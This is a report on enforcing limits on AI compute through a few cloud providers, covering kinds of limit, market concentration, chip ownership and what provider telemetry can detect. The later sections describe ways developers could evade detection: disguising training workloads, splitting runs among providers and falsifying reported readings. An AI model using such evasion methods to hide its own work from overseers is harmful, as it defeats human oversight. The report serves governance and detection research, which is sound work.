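# Enforcing limits on AI compute through a few cloud providers, and whether such limits last

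## What is a limit on compute access, and why ask cloud providers to enforce it?

Compute is the computing work or capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training fits a model to very large amounts of data. Running the finished model for its users, called inference, takes more compute for as long as the model stays in service. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute behind the leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

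An access limit is a rule on who may use AI compute, how much they may use, or for what purpose. The United States has written several, mainly to keep advanced computing away from China's military, and researchers have proposed others to restrain the development of dangerous AI systems. No AI laboratories or states appear to have agreed with one another to cap compute. Predictions about how such a cap would fare therefore have to draw on the related cases of export controls, suspensions of cloud customers and bank regulation, and on the theory of what holds agreements together.

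### From the chip designer to the customer

The work runs on AI chips, processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and one Nvidia model, the H100, is often used as a unit of computing capacity. Operators put several chips into one computer, link thousands of these computers into a cluster, and house the cluster in a data centre with the power and cooling it needs.

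Before a developer uses a chip, a company such as Nvidia designs it, a specialised factory makes it, and a data-centre owner installs it. A cloud provider ("provider" from here on) then rents out the computing capacity, either directly to a customer or through a reseller. One company often fills several of these roles. The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), mostly both own data centres and rent out computing capacity, though Meta mainly uses its chips itself. Newer firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. Elsewhere, different companies fill these roles. When the US government revised its approval programme for foreign data centres in January 2025, it allowed for sites where different companies own the building, own the chips, guard the premises and use the compute, according to Mondaq's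 *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A duty placed on "the provider" can therefore fall on a company that knows little about the final user.

Most developers rent computing power because building a data centre costs a great deal up front and large operators run chips more cheaply. Renting also helps anyone who wants to impose a limit. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that an exporter cannot take a chip back after shipping it or control what the buyer does with it. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can see how much each customer uses and shut off access at any moment.

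Renting also opens a gap in rules written for the sale of goods. Lawyers use the term "remote access" for using the chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). For years the official US position was that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips therefore seemed able to rent time on the same chips in a third country (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

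Captive compute is computing power that a company uses to run its own models on its own chips. It is never rented out, so no outside provider sees the work. This matters because several of the companies best placed to enforce limits also develop AI.

### Four kinds of limit

People use "compute limit" for rules that have little in common, and a provider that can enforce one may be unable to enforce another.

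The simplest limit is a ban on named customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of organisations to which suppliers may not provide controlled goods without a licence. But a listed company can act through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, and in November 2025 it suspended that rule for a year, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains. Under such a rule, a supplier has to know who owns the customer as well as the customer's name.

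A limit on compute access can cap how much computing power a customer can reach at any one time. For example, under the BIS remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS can license access above that threshold. It counts capacity across linked data centres and access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access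 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A threshold on one training run applies to the total computation used to train a single model, however long training takes. As the rules stood in March 2024, the European Union's AI Act was to place extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26. Developers were still allowed to exceed either threshold. A government could turn such a threshold into a limit by telling cloud providers to withhold compute above it until the developer has official approval.

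A customer can stay under a capacity cap at all times and still train a model that crosses a compute threshold. If 750 H100s make up 12 million TPP, each counts for about 16,000, which at 16-bit precision means about 10^15 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, all 750 together would pass the European threshold in about five months. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the same chips would need a little over a year. A customer may also hold a huge cluster and use it only for small models, exceeding the cap without crossing the threshold.

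An agreed ceiling on a whole industry would limit the total compute that all laboratories, or all states, may use. So far there are only proposals, and these resemble a ceiling without quite being one. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggest that a government or an alliance could buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to change the pace of AI progress. They also describe a cryptographic "start switch", which they call speculative, under which a very risky training run could begin only if several parties voted for it. The closest thing in law was the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under which BIS would have presumed approval of chip exports to many countries up to a cap for each. But a single government wrote the rule without anyone else's agreement, and BIS never enforced it before rescinding it in November 2026.

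These limits also differ in who can set them and in what an enforcer must find out.

| Limit | Who can set it | What an enforcer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on named customers | A government by law; a provider in its contracts | Who the customer is and who owns it |
| Cap on capacity held at one time | A government by law; a provider through a quota in its contracts | The number and speed of the chips within the customer's reach, over all sites and resellers |
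| Threshold on one training run | A government by law; developers by voluntary pledge | How many operations the customer used, and whether they all went into one model |
| Ceiling on a whole industry | States by treaty; companies by agreement with each other | Everyone's total, captive compute included |

The evidence gets harder to collect further down the table. A provider can identify a customer from its own paperwork, with some effort to trace ownership. It cannot add up an industry's compute from its own records, because most of it is in other companies' data centers. Voluntary pledges have further weaknesses. Egan and Heim judged that nobody could enforce the safety commitments seven leading US developers had made to the White House, and that these commitments would hardly affect other companies.

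### The case for enlisting a gatekeeper

Governments have long asked private companies to police their own customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding. Banks keep records of transactions and must verify their customers' identities, which is called a know-your-customer check. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the general theory of such arrangements. He defined gatekeeper liability as the liability of private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant whose client is committing fraud. He also set out four conditions under which it makes sense to compel a gatekeeper, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. Kraakman had white-collar crime in mind. His conditions apply fairly well to compute, but not all of them support using cloud providers as gatekeepers.

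The case for enforcement through cloud providers requires serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. This is plausible when the developer is a foreign company or hides behind a shell company, since a fine means little to a firm beyond the reach of the courts. It is less obvious for a large American laboratory, which has an address, assets and a great deal to lose. The problem with such a laboratory is detecting violations. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight of advanced AI often relies on what developers themselves report, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the truth, so a cloud provider is useful as a second source of information.

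Asking a gatekeeper to enforce limits also makes sense only if it lacks sufficient reason to do so on its own. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they earn more when a customer exceeds a limit. Data centres serving Chinese customers grew in South-East Asia while US rules appeared to allow it, which is consistent with this incentive. Providers have some reasons to turn customers away, such as protecting their reputation, and they can include conditions on AI development in their terms of service. But those reasons can't be relied on to outweigh a very large contract.

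Kraakman's next condition is harder to meet. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A provider can stop a customer from using its machines, but a determined customer may still be able to train the model by finding another provider, going to a country with looser rules, or buying chips.

Zittrain's history gives a reason to take this seriously. American courts and legislators dealt with much online wrongdoing by putting pressure on the companies that carried or hosted the material. Then file-sharing software appeared that needed no central service. Grokster, a distributor of such software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but by Zittrain's account the defeat had no practical effect on the spread and use of programs of that kind. Unlike music files, H100 chips can't be copied, so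 a customer who leaves one provider needs chips from another source, and only a small number of companies can supply them in bulk. That makes replacing a provider slower and easier to notice, but still possible.

Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. There is a good case that cloud providers meet this condition. They already measure usage for billing, and chip-hours can be converted into an estimate of total operations. They would have few customers to check, because hardly anyone can afford a frontier training run, and there are far fewer providers able to host one than there are banks. Kraakman would also count harm to innocent third parties, which for compute includes exposing commercial secrets and refusing legitimate customers whose paperwork looks odd. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who favour compute governance, warn that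 it can infringe civil liberties and entrench those who already hold power.

### What a provider would actually do

Heim and colleagues divide the work into four roles. Their paper is conceptual, and they judge feasibility by what data-centre technology can do, because no government had tried the full scheme at the time.

As a securer, the provider protects the chips, the customer's data and the trained model against theft. This matters to a compute limit because a developer who steals a finished model doesn't need the compute used to train it. The authors think current security is adequate against opportunists, if customers do their part, but inadequate against skilled and persistent attackers.

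As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who its customers are and how much compute they use. Providers largely do this already. The records can stay with the provider until an authority has legal grounds to ask for them, so keeping a record and reporting it to a government are separate duties.

As a verifier, a cloud provider compares what a customer claims with what it can observe. If a developer says it trained several small models and no large one, the provider would check that claim against the developer's pattern of compute use and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably confirm identities, recognise very large training runs and estimate the operations used. They do not think a provider can tell what data a customer trained on without looking at the customer's code or data. They also note that a developer could split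 one run among several providers, each of which would see only a fraction that looks harmless, so they want common reporting standards that would let someone combine the providers' reports.

As an enforcer, the provider can refuse service until the developer shows that it has notified the government, slow a suspicious job while someone investigates, switch off one workload, or close the account. Providers routinely close accounts, but without inspecting a customer's work, they can't currently block one particular model while letting the rest continue. The provider can act on its own discoveries or on grounds supplied by police or intelligence agencies.

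Kraakman's terms for what gatekeepers do help show how unequal these tasks are. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a ban on named customers requires little more than that. A chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship, which is closer to what a training threshold requires. Providers control access and have customer records, but it is less certain how much they can see of what customers do with the compute.

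Heim and colleagues say that a company must not escape the rules by labelling its compute as internal, and that their scheme depends on adoption in many countries, because otherwise the work will move to the laxer ones. Good monitoring by a cooperative provider will not settle either point, because both concern compute that the provider does not control. We therefore need to know whether a provider can detect and stop a breach of a compute limit and, if it can, whether the limit lasts once providers resist, or once customers and governments replace those providers with other sources of compute.

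## How much AI compute do a few providers control?

If a government asks a few companies to enforce a limit on AI compute, the limit covers only the compute those companies control. That amount can be roughly estimated from public figures on either customer spending on cloud services or ownership of AI chips. A few American companies lead on both measures, though the two groups differ slightly, and these companies keep much of their compute for their own use.

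### Spending on cloud services

The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Amazon received 26 per cent of that spending, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. The next companies had far smaller shares, with Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each, SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026) at 3 per cent, and CoreWeave and the AI developer Anthropic at 2 per cent each (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

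Economists often reduce such a list to one number, the Herfindahl index, by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. For these eight companies the sum is:

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² = 676 + 361 + 256 + 16 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 1,342

The three largest account for 1,293 of that, so leaving out small companies barely changes the sum. Salesforce, also at 2 per cent, would add 4 points, and the dozen companies at about 1 per cent would add roughly 12 more. Rounding has a larger effect, because a published share of 26 per cent could be anything from 25.5 to 26.5. The eight published figures are consistent with any total between about 1,270 and 1,420.

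All of these totals fall in the middle of the scale that American competition authorities use, so cloud spending is moderately concentrated. The scale dates back to 1982, when the merger guidelines called a market between 1,000 and 1,800 "moderately concentrated" and one above 1,800 "highly concentrated", according to a US Department of Justice note to the 2023 guidelines. The 2023 guidelines also lowered the score above which the agencies may presume a merger between competitors illegal, from 2,500 to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But the index was designed for judging mergers, and someone enforcing a compute limit is more concerned with how many companies must cooperate. Only three would need to cooperate to cover 61 per cent of the spending, however widely the other 39 per cent is scattered.

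Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the cloud market rose from 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 to 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their rounded shares for the third quarter of 2026 add up to 61 per cent, which suggests a small fall, though rounding could account for much of it. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three companies 67 per cent of the whole market in the second quarter, but the individual shares it lists for them, 28, 20 and 15 per cent, add up to 63. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gives 67 per cent as their share of public cloud services alone, which excludes private clouds hosted for single customers, so comparing that figure with the later 61 per cent would wrongly suggest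 a steep fall.

Another research firm, Omdia, gave different shares for the last quarter of 2025: 32 per cent for Amazon, 22 for Microsoft and 12 for Google, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026).

A bigger problem for a compute limit is that most cloud spending has little to do with AI. Synergy attributes only about a third of cloud spending to AI-specific services, and the rest pays for things like ordinary databases and storage. In the first quarter of 2026, neoclouds had 5 per cent of the total market but a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). So the spending figures probably understate the neoclouds' importance to AI.

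### Ownership of the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from chip counts that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million H100s, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

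No register of chips exists, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate who owns them. Most of the world's AI compute consists of Nvidia chips. Epoch uses Nvidia's revenue and prices to estimate how many chips the company sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia doesn't publish which final customers buy how much, but it has said several times that the largest four or five account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that revenue using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each hyperscaler reports spending on buildings and equipment. It estimates that for most of 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13, Amazon and Google for about 9 each, and Oracle for 7 or 8.

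Big buyers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. Epoch corrects for this by multiplying the hyperscalers' chip count by (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*), where *h* is their fraction of the market and *d* is their discount. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, the correction adds 3 to 6 per cent. Epoch then assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. It converts all chips into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's.

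Epoch shows the uncertainty by running the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results. The width of that range depends on what the owner discloses. It is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's TPUs, but only 811,000 to 866,000 for CoreWeave, which has told investors how many chips and how much electrical power it has.

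Those ranges don't cover every source of error. A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to its performance on real work. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, weeks or months before anyone can use them. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Epoch also can't fully break down who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, though the owners include dozens of neoclouds.

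The rise in the hyperscalers' share from 63 to 71 per cent may not continue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, and Epoch cut its estimate of the hyperscalers' share of that quarter's data-centre sales to 53 per cent. One quarter's purchases change the ownership of the total stock only slightly, but these shifted it towards other owners.

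A rough Herfindahl index for chips is between about 1,200 and 1,500, close to the figure for spending. Google has 25 per cent of the chips and Meta about 10. The other three hyperscalers share 36 per cent, and the range covers any split in which none of them is larger than Google. The two measures differ mainly in which companies they include. Meta has almost no cloud business, so it accounts for little of the spending despite its share of the chips. Google has only 16 per cent of the spending because it uses so many of its chips itself. Anthropic, by contrast, counts as a cloud company because customers pay for its models over the internet, but at the end of 2025 it ran those models almost entirely on other companies' chips.

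### Captive compute

Neither measure separates the compute a company rents out from the compute it uses itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud division in 2025. Epoch puts Google's working fleet at about 3.4 million H100-equivalents after allowing for installation, so Google used about 1.7 million itself. Meta had about another 1.7 million in operation and used about half of them for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Adding the roughly 600,000 at xAI brings the compute these companies used themselves to about four million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's working total. This is probably an underestimate because it excludes what Microsoft and Amazon use internally.

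The captive share is larger among the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five laboratories was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used | 90 per cent range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent's |
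| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its parent's |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million. So a rule that covered only rentals would have reached a little under half of the compute these five laboratories used. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the least certain, because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use about 35 per cent of the cloud half of Google's fleet and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent of the whole. It describes much of this as guesswork and gives a range of a third to two thirds.

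### Laboratories with several suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which do rent, have been adding suppliers. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and had also signed with Google in 2025. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. The main agreements that Epoch AI reports for 2026 are these:

| Laboratory | Supplier | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amazon | Cloud contract, February 2026 |
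| Anthropic | Amazon | Expansion of several gigawatts, April 2026, with 1 gigawatt of Trainium chips due in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google | Expansion of several gigawatts, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | New supplier, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | All of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year |

A gigawatt here is a measure of electrical power. At the end of 2025 all of OpenAI's data-centre capacity came to 1.9 gigawatts.

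When a laboratory uses more suppliers, each one has less power over it, but the work is not spread evenly among them. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently for Anthropic alone. That was about 40 per cent of Anthropic's compute by Epoch's middle estimate, so Amazon could have monitored or switched off a large part of Anthropic's work on its own. The new contracts reduce that power but do not eliminate it.

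Suppliers also rent from one another. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers brought in 45 and 20 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers, in which case the neocloud runs the chips but only Microsoft has a contract with the final user. The chain is longer at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the compute, and OpenAI uses it.

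The providers' customers are also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. In an illustration Epoch calls naive, they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. Chip supply might not allow this, but even part of that growth would leave providers depending more heavily on two customers.

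### Providers that develop models, and developers that sell compute

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have their own laboratories working on large models, though Google's appears well ahead of the other two. They also have a financial interest in outside developers' success. All three sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds and keep a share of the revenue, and that share reportedly came to $360 million in 2025. A provider enforcing a limit may therefore be restricting a competitor or a business partner, which gives it mixed motives.

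AI developers have started to sell capacity. xAI was once the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. In 2026, as part of SpaceX, it agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google. SpaceX's 3 per cent share of cloud spending comes from a business it launched this year. Meta signed contracts in 2025 to rent chips from CoreWeave, Google, Nebius and reportedly Oracle, but it may start selling some of its own capacity too. Anthropic and OpenAI are in Synergy's ranking because they sell access to their models and related services, rather than computing capacity. A customer who pays for answers from a model uses chips, but can't use them to train a different large model from scratch.

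### What a rule on rentals would miss

The largest gap would be captive compute, meaning chips that a company owns and uses itself. Google does not need a rental contract to give DeepMind more chips. A rule that bound providers only when they dealt with outside customers would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on rented chips, but leave Google and Meta free to train on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a strong reason to buy chips.

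Anthropic has already begun buying its own AI chips. Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google and supplies them, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI understands that the plan is for one gigawatt of chips in 2026, or about 600,000. Each has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the order equals about 1.4 million H100s, more than everything Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic may still need someone else's data centre to house these chips. The building's owner would then control the power supply and physical access, but might have no duties under a rule on compute rentals, because it would be renting out space and electricity rather than compute.

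A limit would also not cover chips beyond the reach of the country that sets it. Chinese companies' recorded purchases are small by world standards, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The 5 per cent figure excludes these chips, and their owners are unlikely to report them.

Ownership rules would close some of these gaps. A government could require every owner of more than a certain number of AI chips to report what it has and who uses it, whether or not it rents any out. On Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, reports from the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX would cover nearly four fifths of the world's AI compute. The rest came to more than four million H100-equivalents. Whether that is enough to defeat a limit depends on how much of it a barred customer could get.

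## What can a provider log, and can its logs show a breach?

To enforce a limit on the compute it rents out, a provider must be able to tell when a customer has broken it. Normally it has to do so without reading the customer's code or data, because the large providers promise not to look at these without permission or a legal order, and some of their services encrypt the work so that they can't. That leaves metadata, such as records of who paid for the work, which chips it ran on and how much electricity they drew. The evidence on what metadata can reveal comes from engineering analysis and small experiments, not from enforcing a real limit.

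### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024. Their findings cover five kinds of record.

| Record | What it shows | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment (names, tax numbers, bank details, internet addresses) | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Much of it |
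| Chips assigned and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Network traffic between computers | Which machines are working on the same job | Widely | Only by changing the work, usually at a cost in speed |
| Power draw | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Widely | Only by changing the work, at a substantial cost |
| Utilisation (how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are) | The closest measure of operations performed | Some do | Only by changing the work, usually at a cost in speed |

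The billing records are the hardest to dispute because the provider assigns the chips. A customer who rents 10,000 of them cannot make the record show 5,000. A cap on the capacity a customer holds at one time, such as the TPP threshold in US law, is therefore the easiest limit to check from logs, at least for one customer at one provider. A ban on named customers depends on the identity records, which are easier to fake.

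Utilisation is the most informative record, but a provider may not have it. Some customers rent "bare metal", or whole computers on which they run all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network and the power supply, but it may have no software on the machine to read the chips' internal counters.

None of these records directly shows that a customer trained a model with more than a certain number of operations. To show a breach of a training threshold, the provider has to infer what kind of work the chips did and how much.

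### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues start with scale, noting that in 2024 a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a fast network probably planned to train a large model.

For customers on that scale, the provider can look at patterns of activity. A large training run keeps its chips about equally busy throughout, and its machines exchange data in regular patterns. Little traffic passes between the cluster and the internet, whereas a model that serves the public has to receive questions and send back answers. Heim and colleagues suggest that software compare each customer's declaration with these patterns and that staff investigate the doubtful cases.

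There was little evidence for this when Heim and colleagues wrote. Researchers had trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, on records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at MIT. The best classifiers could distinguish ten designs of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so real customers' work would vary more. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In the same year, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved both classifying work without invading customers' privacy and classifying it when a customer is trying to mislead the classifier.

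Two experiments in 2026 made progress on both. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, using at most eight GPUs together. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that they disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. None of these readings contains the customer's code or data. They then built a classifier to label each half-minute of activity as training or not.

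The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the samples correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training.

When breaches are rare, a 3 per cent false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs. At these rates it would catch all or nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990 jobs, so about three in four alarms would be false. The published rates are for half-minute samples, and a provider could watch a job for weeks before judging it. Watching for longer would reduce the errors if they are random, but it would not help a customer whose ordinary work always looks like training.

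Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen, by repeatedly training it on all kinds of disguise except one and testing it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent. It fell to 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings, and in the worst case the classifier detected only 43 per cent. Disguised training was much easier to detect when it was spread over several GPUs, with at least 99.6 per cent detected. This is encouraging because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip, but frontier clusters have tens of thousands of chips, far more than the eight tested.

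Training is hard to hide partly because its extra computation uses energy. A model needs about three times as much computation to learn from a piece of text as it needs just to process it.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable when a customer rents machines on which the provider runs the underlying software, but much less so when a company trains on its own chips, because the company controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them.

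An inspector's own sensor would avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. From power draw alone, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

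Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the training data. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 per cent for the other. An extra rule raised this to 98 per cent or more, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule would work against a new disguise.

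The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. A customer who hides the type of work therefore has to rent more chips or keep them longer (about three times as much, at the upper end), and the billing records show the extra use. The method also has a practical drawback, because someone has to install and guard the sensors in the data centre.

### Estimating how much compute a customer used

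The amount of work follows from four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches. It falls when chips wait for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. At 16-bit precision each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If utilisation is 40 per cent, the total is:

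10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost exactly the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider knows from its bills how many chips were used, of what type and for how long, but it may have to guess their utilisation, and that guess determines whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold.

| Utilisation | FLOP after 30 days | Days needed to reach 10^25 |
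|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 × 10^25 | 39 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 29 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 23 |
| 100% (theoretical maximum) | 2.6 × 10^25 | 12 |

A provider with only billing records could rule out a breach by a customer who had this cluster for less than 12 days, because the chips could not have done enough 16-bit work in that time. If the customer kept it for more than 39 days and the chips were in steady use, the provider would have good reason to question the customer. Between 12 and 39 days, the billing records are inconclusive.

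Providers can estimate the computation done more closely by measuring it directly. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and Heim and colleagues think that these, together with data traffic, can give a fairly precise total. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Utilisation figures can also mislead, because monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. A chip can show 100 per cent utilisation by that measure while performing only 40 per cent of the operations it is capable of.

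Peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the provider may not know which the customer used. Even specialists' estimates can differ considerably. Heim and colleagues say in a footnote that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The footnote doesn't include the speed they assumed, but with the 16-bit speed used above, the formula gives about 38,000.

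Even an accurate measurement of total compute gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. The customer in the example could have trained one model with 10^25 operations or ten models with 10^24 each, and the total would be the same. Network records help distinguish these cases, because machines that never exchanged data were probably not training the same model. If the records don't show which happened, the provider has to ask the customer for an explanation and check it against the logs.

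### What one provider's logs miss

Some breaches would not show up even if every provider kept perfect logs of its own machines.

A developer could split a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues consider splitting fairly easy to detect across a single company's data centres, because the company can see all its own records, but hard to detect across different companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes the same point and adds that such splitting has become much more feasible because newer training methods need less communication between sites. It is still uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

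Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold offers some protection. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to build the next generation without crossing it at any of them, and few providers are large enough. This is a good argument about big advances, but it doesn't cover a model that only slightly exceeds the threshold. A regulator also can't treat the use of several providers as suspicious in itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use several for ordinary commercial reasons.

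The proposed remedy is for providers to pool their reports with a regulator. Suppose three providers each report that the same customer used 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one quarter. No single report reaches 10^25, but the sum is 1.2 × 10^25, so the regulator can ask whether it all went into one model. This works only if providers report customers who are well below the threshold and identify each customer in the same way. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer was using compute. A provider that hosts only a short part of a long run may still notice an unusually high rate.

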